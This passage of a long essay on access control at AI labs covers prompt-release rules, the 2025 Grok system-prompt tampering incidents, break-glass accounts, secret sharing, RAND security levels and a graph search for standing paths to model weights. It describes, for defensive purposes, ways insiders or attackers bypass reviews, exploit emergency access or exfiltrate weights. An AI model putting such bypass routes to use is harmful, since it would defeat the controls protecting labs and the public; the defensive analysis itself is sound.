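The release program still has permanent write access to the live prompt after people lose theirs. In effect, so does anyone who can edit the program's rules, use the build system's signing key or administer version control. If Ines can delete the rule requiring a reviewer for prompt changes, she can change the prompt alone.

Google treats a change to a service's release rules as a code change that needs review. An AI lab should probably require more approvers for changes to these rules than for changes to an ordinary prompt, since people seldom have a good reason to change the rules.

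Google has also described the drawbacks of its "safe proxies", programs through which engineers run risky commands. The access rules may contain mistakes, and an attacker could take over the central machine. Google limits the second risk by making the proxy act under its user's identity, so it has few privileges of its own. A release program cannot work this way, because the people who propose changes have no write access for it to use.

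The lab can instead limit what each release program may do. Czapiński and Wolafka recommend letting automation manage only specific assets, capping how fast it makes changes and having it consult a separate safety check. A program that releases prompts should not be able to switch off filters or read weights. It also has to be the only normal way to change the prompt, because an old administration page that can still edit live settings would let people bypass it.

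### Restoring the approved settings

A lab can catch direct edits with *configuration enforcement*, in which a program compares the actual settings with the approved ones and corrects any differences. OpenAI said in 2024 that it required multi-party approval before deployment and that its build system enforced the expected configuration of its research infrastructure on every change, usually several times a day.

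If such a program ran every six hours, an unauthorised edit would last three hours on average. But OpenAI described checks that run when somebody makes a change, so an edit late on a Friday could last longer. A system prompt is small enough to compare every minute. Google's equivalent check runs at least once a day and alerts a service's owners instead of correcting the problem.

Enforcement does not help if an attacker changes the approved copy, so the lab must protect that copy too. Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3 describes such protections for code repositories containing model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, specific teams own critical files, and all changes must carry a cryptographic signature.

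Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, including minor updates to changes already approved. This saves time, but an attacker could get a harmless change approved and then add the harmful part in an update. A person should therefore still review every update to a safety filter. OpenAI and Anthropic described these rules for research and security systems, and neither account establishes that they also cover live system prompts.

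### The Grok incidents

In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out. Babuschkin argued that "the system is working as it should", since xAI had left the prompt visible to users.

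VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports that a former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, publicly asked whether people could change the prompt without review. According to eWeek, Babuschkin said that code reviewers had missed the change. If so, xAI already had a review process, and its reviewers missed a plain English sentence that protected the company's owner.

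On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody changed the prompt for the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok began mentioning claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said the change was unauthorised and that its review process for prompts "was circumvented".

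xAI promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team (Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* quotes the statement). It did not disclose who had made the change or how, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. But "circumvented" implies that someone could change the live prompt without completing the review. A release program that rejected unapproved text would probably have prevented this, unless the same person could also change the program.

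Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed an update to code that fed into the bot, made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. KEYT reports that the update was active for 16 hours and included instructions describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts, which the company updated by hand. xAI said it removed the old code responsible and restructured the system.

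| Control | Where it would have helped | Evidence that xAI adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Release program that rejects unapproved prompts | Probably May, and February if nobody approved the change | xAI promised further checks but did not specify them |
| Test questions and gradual release | Probably all three incidents, especially May, when the odd replies were easy to spot | Not among the promises xAI made in May |
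| 24-hour monitoring | Could have shortened the May and July incidents | xAI promised a team, but the July update still lasted 16 hours |
| Public prompts | Users found the February change because they could see the prompt | Yes, but the public history was incomplete in July |

The evidence that xAI kept its promises is strongest for publication. Willison (2025) shows that xAI's prompt corrections later in July appeared on GitHub as separate changes. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly published the full prompts for several Grok products, while Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their main models. Publishing each prompt automatically on release would keep the public copy current. That copy should also include any instructions that other code adds.

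None of these controls would stop a change that the company's leaders want. In July 2025, xAI itself told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). The New York Times later asked Grok 41 political questions using system prompts from different dates (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third (FlowingData, 2025, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*). The published prompts let outsiders measure the effect, but only after xAI had made the changes.

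### Urgent safety fixes

Review can also delay changes that make a model safer. Suppose somebody finds a way past the biological weapons filter on a Friday evening. Releasing the fix over a week would leave some users able to exploit the gap for days, and Google's rule against starting a new stage at night or on a weekend would lengthen the delay.

However, most of this delay comes from the gradual release, and very little from the review. Beekley and Bird say getting a colleague to approve an urgent command "takes a minute". In its 2025 report, Anthropic aimed to strengthen its filters against newly discovered jailbreaks within days to weeks, so 20 minutes of review would add about half a per cent to a three-day fix. A lab can also shorten the stages in an emergency. On the service with a million conversations an hour, a ten-minute stage at 5 per cent of traffic would expose about 8,300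 conversations to any mistake in a new prompt.

To act faster, the lab can approve a stricter filter setting in advance and let one on-call engineer turn it on, while requiring two people to turn it off. The stricter setting will block some legitimate requests, so someone should review it the next day. The lab could also let one engineer restore a previous package, since reviewers have already approved it. But Czapiński and Wolafka warn that people could use this to restore a package with a known security flaw, so the lab should remove flawed packages from the list an engineer can restore.

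The lab still needs an emergency route for when no approver is available, but skipping review can make a problem worse. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a YouTube outage in which a risky fix caused a chain of further failures, and recommends taking only as much risk as the severity of the incident justifies. Grok's February prompt change was also meant as a quick fix. According to eWeek, Babuschkin said the employee had seen negative posts on X and "thought it would help".

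## Emergency access and the administrators of the access system

An emergency route for changing a safety filter helps only while the lab's access systems are working. If the access broker fails, nobody can get a new grant, including the engineers who would repair the broker.

When the broker fails, it has to refuse everyone, because otherwise an attacker could reach the model weights by crashing it. O'Reilly's *The Intersection of Security and Reliability*, a book chapter about Google's practices, explains that some electronic locks do the opposite, opening in a power cut so that people can leave the building. During a failure, a few people still need a way in that does not depend on the broker. This is *break-glass access*, an emergency route that skips normal approval, raises an alarm and leads to a review afterwards.

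### How responders get locked out

On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command meant to assess network capacity disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from each other and from the internet. According to Facebook (2021), a tool that should have blocked the command had a bug. The company's DNS servers, which translate web names into addresses, then became unreachable. This broke many of the internal tools that engineers use to investigate outages. The engineers could not reach the data centres through the normal network or the separate backup network, so Facebook had to send people there. Strict physical security slowed them, and the routers were hard to modify even on site.

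Facebook argued that better day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. An AI lab has even more reason to accept slow recovery to protect its weights, because a theft, unlike an outage, cannot be reversed.

Some delays have no such benefit. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that security systems kept staff from tools they needed during two outages in late 2025, and that *circular dependencies*, in which a repair tool relies on the system that needs repair, made some of the delays worse. Customers who were not already logged in also could not change their settings, because Cloudflare's login page used the company's own bot test, which had failed.

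A lab can also lock itself out without an outage. Microsoft describes a customer whose administrators are all eligible for their roles but not active in them. Activating a role requires approval, and the customer has named no approvers. Active administrators are the default approvers, but there are none, so nobody can approve a request. The customer has literally zero standing privilege and can no longer administer its own systems.

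### A break-glass procedure

Suppose the broker at Ines's lab crashes at 2 a.m. on a Saturday and won't restart. The lab could follow a procedure like this one, which is based on Microsoft's advice but narrows the scope and adds a second person.

1. The on-call engineer and a colleague open a safe and take a hardware key from a sealed envelope. The lab keeps a second key for another emergency account in a different building.
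2. They sign in to the emergency account from a machine that the lab reserves for this purpose. The sign-in does not depend on the broker, the normal staff login or anybody's phone.
3. The sign-in alerts the whole security team through a service outside the lab's own network.
4. The account lets them read the broker's fault logs, restart it and restore its last approved settings. It cannot open checkpoints, use decryption keys or edit audit logs.
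5. Once the broker works, they sign out. The lab cancels the used key and seals a new one in the safe.
6. Reviewers who took no part in the repair compare the logs with what the repair required, and decide whether this was a real emergency or misuse.

The narrow scope in step 4 matters most. Microsoft's own emergency accounts hold the Global Administrator role, one of the most powerful it offers, because they exist to recover from almost any failure. An AI lab can let its emergency account repair the broker without letting it read weights. If the broker is down, Ines's debugging can wait until morning, and the programs that serve the public model already have their own access. Few emergencies require a person to open a checkpoint, so the emergency account should not have permission to open one.

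An alarm on emergency access cannot make up for overly broad permissions, because a thief may need only 13 minutes to copy a terabyte of weights, and a security team alerted at 2 a.m. may need longer than that to find out whether the emergency is real.

An emergency credential also has to be exempt from some of the usual rules, which means somebody holds a standing privilege. Microsoft requires the account's role to be permanently active and its credential not to expire, and tells customers to exempt the account from policies that could block the sign-in. Google calls short-lived credentials a "time bomb" in an outage that outlasts them, and advises making emergency credentials last longer than any expected outage. Renewing them early helps, because a seven-day credential replaced only when it expires could have just an hour left when an outage begins. If the lab replaces it every day, responders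 always have at least six days left.

A sealed credential can turn out to be unusable when it is needed, as Google found in 2012. Its internal password manager crashed after thousands of employees looked up a new Wi-Fi password for the company's buses. Restarting it required a smart card kept in a safe, but an engineer in Australia could not open the local safe because its combination was stored in the password manager. A colleague in California had memorised the combination to another safe, but the card inside produced an error. The engineers in Australia spent an hour drilling their safe open and got the same error with their card. After another hour, they realised that the cards had been inserted the wrong way round.

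A drill would probably have revealed both problems. Microsoft recommends testing emergency accounts at least every 90 days and checking that the alarm goes off. It also recommends changing the safe's combination whenever someone who knows it leaves. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* also recommends replacing the credentials every 90 days and immediately after staff changes.

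Companies differ on how many people should have emergency access. Google recommends restricting it to the team responsible for keeping a system running, and allowing some kinds only from "panic rooms" with extra physical security. Cloudflare says its emergency routes were open to only a handful of people and reached few tools. It decided this was too restrictive, so it built backup routes to 18 key services and rehearsed them with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026. That makes sense for a company whose main product is a network that has to stay up. An AI lab could give a similarly large group emergency access to its public service, but it should limit the route for repairing the broker to a few people, because anyone who controls the broker can grant access to everything else.

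### RAND's warning

Security experts interviewed by RAND described a more dangerous kind of emergency access. Even in systems with several layers of access control and encryption, certain people in operations, legal departments or law enforcement may have their own "break glass" access to sensitive information, such as all the relevant encryption keys. They may have this access for emergencies, administration or legal compliance.

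RAND is concerned about this access because it bypasses many of the other defences and often covers extremely sensitive material that an attacker could not easily reach any other way. RAND adds that some of the departments that hold it lack technical skill, which makes them easier to attack.

Compliance access is easier to remove than emergency access because it is rarely urgent. A lawyer answering a court order usually has days to get normal approval, and probably needs messages or customer records rather than model weights. Giving a lab's legal department permanent access to everything saves little time and creates a large risk. The same applies to special accounts for senior staff. Google warns that accounts that bypass the normal ways of revoking access are very attractive to attackers.

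Attackers can also create an emergency. RAND describes how they might disrupt a critical service so that staff, hurrying to fix it, bypass some defences, for example by connecting debugging equipment to an isolated network. A lab should therefore treat any use of break-glass access as a possible attack until it knows why the system failed. It can also make such emergencies rarer by running independent copies of the broker in several places, so that staff don't need break-glass access when one copy crashes.

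### Who still has access

Several groups still have standing access after researchers and ordinary engineers lose theirs. They include anyone who can use the broker's signing key, who is usually one of the broker's administrators.

| Who | What they can do without a grant | What can limit them |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators of the broker | Make themselves eligible, or remove an approval rule | A second person for every rule change, and logs they cannot edit |
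| Owners of the cloud account | Give anyone any permission, or delete the storage | Credentials in a safe, and backups in an account with different owners |
| Key managers | Let any account decrypt checkpoints | No access to the encrypted files |
| Machine administrators | Read weights in a running machine's memory | Wiping machines before anyone logs in, and confidential computing |
| Cloud and data-centre staff | Reach the hardware or the provider's own management tools | Customer approval, keys held outside the cloud, and physical security |

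Having different people manage the storage and the keys helps only if nobody controls both. If the files and keys are in the same cloud account, its owner can usually give themselves access to both, so the lab should put the keys in a second account with different owners.

Whoever controls an owner account can also destroy the company. In 2014 an attacker took over the administrative tools of Code Spaces, a service that stored software code, and deleted all its data and backups. O'Reilly reports that this put Code Spaces out of business within hours. Giving its programmers only short-lived access would not have helped, since the attacker already controlled the tools that governed their access.

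Contractors can be part of this remainder even if no one has listed them. RAND cites the breach of the retailer Target, in which attackers broke into a heating and ventilation contractor and then used its access to Target's network. A lab's list should include the companies that maintain its buildings and equipment, at least those that can connect to a network or enter a machine room.

### What customers can control in the cloud

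Cloud companies restrict their own staff much as a lab restricts Ines. Google Cloud says its staff have no access to customer data by default, and need a valid reason and another person's approval to get it. Some services also let the customer decide whether to allow the access.

In Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, the process usually begins when a customer asks for help. If a support engineer cannot solve the problem with standard tools, the engineer requests higher permissions through Microsoft's just-in-time system, and a Microsoft manager may have to approve the request. If the work requires direct access to customer data, the customer must approve it too. The request expires if the customer does not answer within four days. If the customer agrees, the engineer gets access for a stated period, and the customer's logs record the decision.

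The customer's approvers must already hold an active role when the request begins, which conflicts with zero standing privilege. If everyone at Ines's lab is only eligible for the cloud account's owner role, nobody can answer the request. Microsoft offers a separate approver role, which is much safer to leave active than the owner role.

Customer approval has several gaps:

| Situation | Microsoft's Customer Lockbox | Google Cloud's Access Approval |
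|---|---|---|
| Major outage | Microsoft can act without asking | Engineers can reach data without the customer's approval |
| Legal demand | No request to the customer | Google's legal team reviews it, and tells the customer if the law allows |
| Accidental exposure during repairs | No request to the customer | Google investigates accidental access after detecting it |
| Unsupported service | No protection from this feature | No protection from this feature |

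The last gap is in which services Customer Lockbox covers. It covers most of the main Azure services, including Azure Storage, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent guide. But Microsoft's list of supported services does not include Azure Machine Learning, its model-training service. A lab should confirm that Customer Lockbox covers the service where it keeps its checkpoints.

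Logs have gaps too, so an empty log is weak evidence that nobody has read a file. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* states that customers see no entry if the law forbids Google from telling them. The logs also omit access by Google Cloud's standard automated systems, whose code Google reviews.

Keeping the master key outside the cloud gives the lab more control. With Google's Key Access Justifications, the lab receives a reason with each request to use its key, and Google's staff cannot decrypt stored data unless the lab approves. This protects stored checkpoints even during an outage, when Access Approval does not apply. It protects a running model less, because the machine needs the weights in readable form, and confidential computing only partly solves that problem.

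### Requiring several people at once

The lab still needs to protect a few secrets that would give their holder full access, such as a recovery key that can decrypt every checkpoint if the key service is lost. A single person holding the key could steal it or be unreachable when the lab needs it. *K-of-n control* addresses both problems by authorizing *n* people and requiring any *k* of them to act together.

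Ordinary multi-party approval can work this way, with the broker counting approvals. But it fails if the broker is down, or if one of its administrators changes the required number. *Secret sharing*, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979, enforces the required number mathematically.

The idea comes from geometry. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Three points determine a parabola of the form *y* = *s* + *ax* + *bx*². To require three people, the lab makes *s* the secret, picks *a* and *b* at random, and gives each person one point on the curve.

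Suppose the secret is 42 and the curve is *y* = 42 + 5*x* + 2*x*². The five holders receive the values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 49, 60, 75, 94 and 117. The first three can recover the secret by calculating 3 × 49 − 3 × 60 + 75 = 42. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Two holders cannot, because for every possible secret a parabola passes through both their points. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only remainders after division by a large prime, so that two holders learn nothing about the secret from their shares.

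If each holder is reachable 90 per cent of the time, the chance that at least three of the five are available is:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 99.1%

In the formula, 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose exactly three and exactly four people from five. The same formula gives the chance that an attacker controls at least three holders, which is about 1 in 100,000 if each holder has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised.

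| Holders required, out of five | Chance that enough are reachable | Chance that enough are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 99.95% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 99.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 91.9% | 1 in 20 million |
| 5 | 59.0% | 1 in 10 billion |

Requiring three of five holders makes the recovery key both more likely to be available and less likely to be compromised than relying on one person, who would be reachable 90 per cent of the time and compromised 1 per cent of the time. Requiring four would leave the lab unable to use the key about one time in 12, although it looks much safer against compromise.

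These figures assume that the holders fail independently, which they rarely do. Google points out that people who approve each other's requests often use the same centrally managed computers, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into all. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared flaw, the risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Google's remedy is to require confirmation on a second kind of device, such as a locked-down phone, for very risky operations. This does not stop a dishonest employee, who has both devices.

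A shared manager can have a similar effect. Google notes that engineers may be reluctant to refuse a request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. If three holders would do whatever their manager asked, the risk is at least as high as the chance that the manager is compromised. If that chance is 1 per cent, the risk is at least a thousand times the calculated figure. The holders should work in different parts of the company and be able to report pressure to a security team outside their chain of command.

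Collusion breaks the assumption because one dishonest holder can recruit others. The chance that at least one of the five is dishonest is about 5 per cent. If each of the other four has a 10 per cent chance of joining, the chance of getting two recruits is also about 5 per cent. The combined risk is about 1 in 400. The true figure may be lower, since a person who refuses may report the attempt.

All the holders can also become unreachable at once. If all five rely on one phone network that is down 2 per cent of the time, the chance of reaching three falls from 99.1 to about 97 per cent. Microsoft advises giving an emergency device two routes to the network that are unlikely to fail together.

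Secret sharing also stops protecting the secret once the holders combine their shares. If they do so on an ordinary laptop, whoever controls the laptop gets the recovery key. The holders should combine their shares inside a hardware security module, and the lab should replace the key and issue new shares after each use.

### How to read "zero"

A lab has to keep some standing access so that it can repair its own access system. "Zero standing privilege" can reasonably mean that ordinary staff and programs hold no sensitive access between tasks, and that only a short list of named people and systems keep it, each for a stated purpose and under close monitoring. That list should also include long training runs and model-serving programs.

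Shortening the list of people with standing access is still a large improvement. Suppose Ines's lab has 200 researchers and 22 administrators who can all reach weights at any time, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised in a given year. An attacker then has about a 20 per cent chance of getting at least one account with standing access. Removing the researchers' standing access cuts that to about 2 per cent, though an attacker who knows who the 22 administrators are will concentrate on them.

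The lab can then check which of the 22 could read the flagship weights alone. If ten are broker administrators, account owners and key managers, it can split their powers so that each needs a second person to get access. The other 12 might be machine administrators, who are harder to restrict because the weights are in the memory of the machines they maintain. A lab that claims zero standing privilege should be able to say how many people could read its weights alone.

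## Published requirements and how compliance is checked

None of the main published requirements makes a lab disclose how many people could read its weights acting alone. Most limit access to people who need it, but only a few require that access to end. A permanent permission can therefore satisfy a least-privilege rule for years, as long as its holder still needs it for the job.

### Laws and government standards

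The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Both laws leave the choice of controls to the developer, and neither requires just-in-time access.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU law by following its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025). Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer authorises only the people and software that need access to unreleased weights, enforces this limit with multi-factor authentication, and audits access at least every six months. Ines's old permanent role could pass every audit because she does read checkpoints.

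NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a catalogue that US federal agencies must use for their own systems and that companies can adopt voluntarily. It includes least privilege and several other controls that bear on temporary access. One of these, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, requires systems to automatically remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts after a set period, "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator". It is in NIST's baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems, but it applies only to accounts that the organisation has classed as temporary, so it would not affect a permanent role on Ines's ordinary account.

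NIST's control on dynamic privileges comes closer to just-in-time access. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* quotes NIST's explanation that people's identities stay fairly constant while the permissions they need change, so the system should decide whether to allow access at the time of use. Another control requires two authorised people to approve certain commands, and NIST suggests rotating this duty to make collusion harder.

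Both controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. A lab could require two people to delete a backup but only one to read the weights, and still truthfully say it had adopted dual authorisation.

### RAND's benchmarks

RAND says its 2024 security levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. At SL1, it asks for least privilege based on a few predefined roles, such as engineering and human resources. SL2 adds a hardware key that people must use for every sensitive action or whenever about a minute has passed since they last used it, though the permission behind the key can still be permanent.

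At SL3, RAND says that "no one has persistent access". One of its examples is that people must renew their permissions periodically, but it does not say how often, so a lab that renewed everyone's access each January could claim to comply. The other SL3 rules are more precise:

- At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output.
- At most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network.
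- At most 20 may make copies, and each copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

Ines's lab would probably fail SL3 even with a well-run broker. RAND aims to reduce the number of people with authorised access, so all 200 people eligible to read checkpoints should presumably count towards the caps. Ines's four-hour grant to read a checkpoint would also break the rules unless she used a computer cut off from outside networks or an interface that made copying difficult. RAND acknowledges that popular debugging and interpretability software does not meet this requirement.

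RAND also brings in time limits by reference. For systems other than those that protect the weights directly, each level from SL1 to SL4 cites a stage of a "zero trust" maturity model from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CMS's *Zero Trust Maturity Identity Pillar*, a guide from the agency that runs Medicare, describes what the stages mean for access:

| RAND level | Stage | How the organisation gives access |
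|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Traditional | Permanently, with periodic review |
| SL2 | Initial | With an expiry date and automated review |
| SL3 | Advanced | For a particular need and session |
| SL4 | Optimal | Just in time, and only as much as each action needs |

SecurityWeek lists automated just-in-time access among the goals of CISA's model. RAND's 2024 report requires such access through that model at SL4 for assets such as source code. For the weights themselves, the report's nearest equivalent is a vaguer SL3 rule against persistent access.

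SL4 also requires at least 24 hours to pass before a change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect. The delay prevents an attacker who controls several employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight, before anyone else sees it.

SL5 rules out some forms of emergency access. Nobody may work with the system alone, and a lab must not have an alternative way to recover a lost key, even if the data is then lost permanently. A recovery key split among five holders would break the rule on key recovery. A lab that followed that rule would need several copies of its weights, encrypted under different keys, so that losing one key did not destroy the model.

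RAND's report on algorithmic insights, published on 20 July 2026, names just-in-time access. At the third of its five levels, administrators receive short-lived credentials tied to a ticket or change request, and every relevant system automatically removes the permission after a set period. Level 3 also includes "privilege bracketing", in which administrators do routine work from a low-privilege account and switch to a more powerful one only for a defined task. Level 4 adds two-person access to the most sensitive insights and working copies of data that expire automatically.

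The level 3 rules on temporary access apply to the people who run the systems. Researchers who read the documents on those systems get access through membership lists for each project compartment. The lab reviews the lists regularly, but a researcher can stay on one for years.

Another RAND guide, which covers AI security more broadly, recommends encrypting weights and restricting access by role and privilege. Its list of controls for weights does not include a time limit on access.

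### The SL5 draft and company promises

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a voluntary draft from a non-profit task force. Its acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. It sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custody of the weights (SenL-5). Under the draft, employers repeat background checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, where they also interview the employee and references.

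Two people must authorise any operation on the weights, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. Tomas could therefore approve Ines's request only if one of them were a custodian. Only custodians may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

The draft's access-control and personnel sections set no time limit on access. This gap matters less because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and the task force intends to combine it with existing government requirements, which cover more routine controls. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practices at leading AI developers fall short of SL5, and that developers will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research.

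Anthropic has made the clearest promise about time limits of any of the developers, with the automatic expiry in its ASL-3 protections. OpenAI described expiring grants in 2024 but did not list them in its later framework. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly in line with particular RAND levels, so any time limit comes from RAND's text.

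| Source | Status | Main rule on access | Time limit or just-in-time access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Only people and software that need it | No, only an audit every six months |
| NIST | Binding on US federal agencies | Least privilege | For temporary and emergency accounts |
| RAND SL1 and SL2 | Voluntary | Least privilege, plus a hardware key at SL2 | Not for weights |
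| RAND SL3 and above | Voluntary | No persistent access, and caps on numbers | Yes, but with no maximum length |
| RAND on insights, level 3 and above | Voluntary | Compartments and need to know | Just-in-time access for administrators |
| SL5 standard | Voluntary draft | Two people, including a custodian | Not in its access-control or personnel sections |
| Anthropic | Company promise | Approval by a second person | Automatic expiry, of unstated length |
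| OpenAI | Company promise | Multi-party approval for unreleased weights | Described in 2024, but not in the later list |
| Google DeepMind | Company policy | Refers to RAND's levels | Only through RAND |

### Searching for a standing path

A lab that promises expiring access can still leave a way round it. The usual audit lists everyone who has permission to read the weights, but it misses people who could give themselves that permission. To find them, the lab can draw its permissions as a graph and search it:

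1. Make a point, or node, for every person, program, group, role, job, machine, key and protected file.
2. Draw an arrow from one node to another wherever the first can use, change or act as the second.
3. Remove every arrow that somebody else would have to approve at the time of use.
4. Start at the weights and follow the remaining arrows backwards. Everyone reached has a standing path.

This example has five nodes: two people called Ines and Priya, a group, a role and the flagship weights. The broker puts researchers in the group for four hours at a time. Priya, an engineer, has never had access to weights, but she set up the group and can still edit its membership.

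| From | To | What the arrow means | New approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Group | The broker can add her | Yes |
| Priya | Group | She can add or remove members | No |
| Group | Role | Members receive the role | No |
| Role | Weights | The role can read them | No |

At midnight the group is empty, so an ordinary audit would report that nobody has access. The search removes the arrow from Ines to the group because she needs approval to join. It then works back from the weights through the role and the group to Priya. Priya could add herself to the group, read the weights and remove herself, and the broker would have no record of a request.

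The lab can fix this by letting only the broker edit the group. Removing Priya's editing rights closes her standing path and that of anyone who could log in as her, such as a help-desk worker able to reset her password. The lab should then run the search again on a larger graph that includes the broker's rules, because someone may control them.

An arrow stays if the broker approves the request automatically, because no person has to agree. If the weights are encrypted, the search should report only people who can reach both the file and its key. Training runs and the programs that serve the public model will always appear in the results, along with anyone who can change their code. A lab should therefore compare the results with its list of approved exceptions and investigate every name that is not on the list.

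In 1976, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no program can determine, for every possible permission system, whether someone could eventually gain a particular right. The graph search avoids this problem by assuming that people have already used every power they have to change permissions. It may therefore report paths that would not work in practice, so someone has to check them. BloodHound, an open-source tool, runs this kind of search on Microsoft directories, and attackers use it too.

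The graph is only as complete as the lab's records. It will not show a token that still works after a grant has ended, a decrypted copy in a temporary folder or a contractor whom nobody listed, so the lab also needs people to try to break in. At SL3, RAND recommends giving employee credentials, the system's design and its code to an outside team. At SL4, RAND also recommends software that runs inside the protected environment and continually tries to copy itself and contact the internet.

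### Useful measures

Five numbers would tell a lab's managers, or an outsider, a good deal about how its access system works.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Identities with a standing path | Run the graph search, and count people and programs separately | The lab left some systems out of the graph |
| Median grant length | Take the middle value of all grants in a month | A few very long grants do not affect it |
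| Share of grants used | Divide grants with at least one logged action by all grants | One quick read makes an eight-hour grant count as used |
| Withdrawal time | Withdraw test grants during a read, and time how long data keeps flowing | An average hides the slowest system |
| Break-glass uses | Count every use, with drills listed separately | Zero may mean that the alarm is broken |

The median length of a grant can be short even when a few long grants account for most of the hours granted. Suppose a lab makes 400 grants in a month, of which 390 last four hours and ten last six weeks. The median is four hours, but the ten long grants account for 87 per cent of the hours granted. The lab should therefore report the total hours and the longest grant as well as the median.

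Organizations need to test how long it takes to withdraw access on each kind of system, including attached disks. They should report the slowest result, since a thief will look for the slowest system.

A lab could also lower its median grant length by splitting each long grant into several short ones, which helps a thief willing to steal gradually. Reporting the number of grants per person would reveal this.

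### Evidence that it works

Security companies have found that most cloud permissions go unused. Palo Alto Networks reported in 2022 on more than 680,000 identities in 18,000 cloud accounts at about 200 organisations, and found that 99 per cent had permissions they had not used for 60 days. Microsoft reported in 2023 that identities used about 1 per cent of the permissions they held. Both companies sell products that find and remove excess permissions, and neither studied a random sample of organisations.

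These percentages probably overstate the danger in one way. A ready-made cloud role can include thousands of actions, so someone who needs 50 of them will appear to leave almost everything unused, although many of the others may be harmless. But the percentages also leave out much of the problem that just-in-time access addresses. Ines's permission to read checkpoints counts as used if she opens one file in 60 days, even though it goes unused for nearly all of that time.

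No published study seems to measure whether just-in-time access reduces breaches. The closest is probably Google's estimate of how many past outages safer production changes could have prevented, but it does not cover attacks.

A direct study of whether just-in-time access reduces breaches would be difficult. If 2 per cent of companies a year had a serious breach through standing access, and just-in-time access halved that, researchers would need about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. But only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. Companies that adopt just-in-time access also tend to have better security in general, so a simple comparison would overstate its effect.

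A lab can learn more from its own exercises. For example, it could give a red team 20 randomly chosen researchers' accounts for a day each. Under standing access, the team should be able to read checkpoints with all 20. If each researcher receives two four-hour grants a week, the earlier formula predicts that a team that only waits for those grants will succeed with five or six accounts. A much higher number would mean that the team had bypassed the broker or that approvers were accepting its requests. The exercise would test the control against people trying to defeat it, though it would not measure breaches.

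### Outside checks

An outside auditor could run the graph search too, but would need a complete export of the lab's permissions. Checking a sample of identities is not enough, because a thief may need only one standing path. If a lab has 5,000 identities and an auditor finds no standing path among 60 chosen at random, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 250 of the 5,000 have one.

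In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR now have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. They should be able to ask engineers how people get access to weights in practice and compare the answers with the written policy. They may not be able to see everyone's permissions, since most employees cannot.

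Redactions could matter more for access controls than for most subjects, since labs have good reason to hide details that would help an attacker. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report already has such redactions. But an attacker would learn very little from the number of people with a standing path, so a lab would find it hard to justify withholding it.

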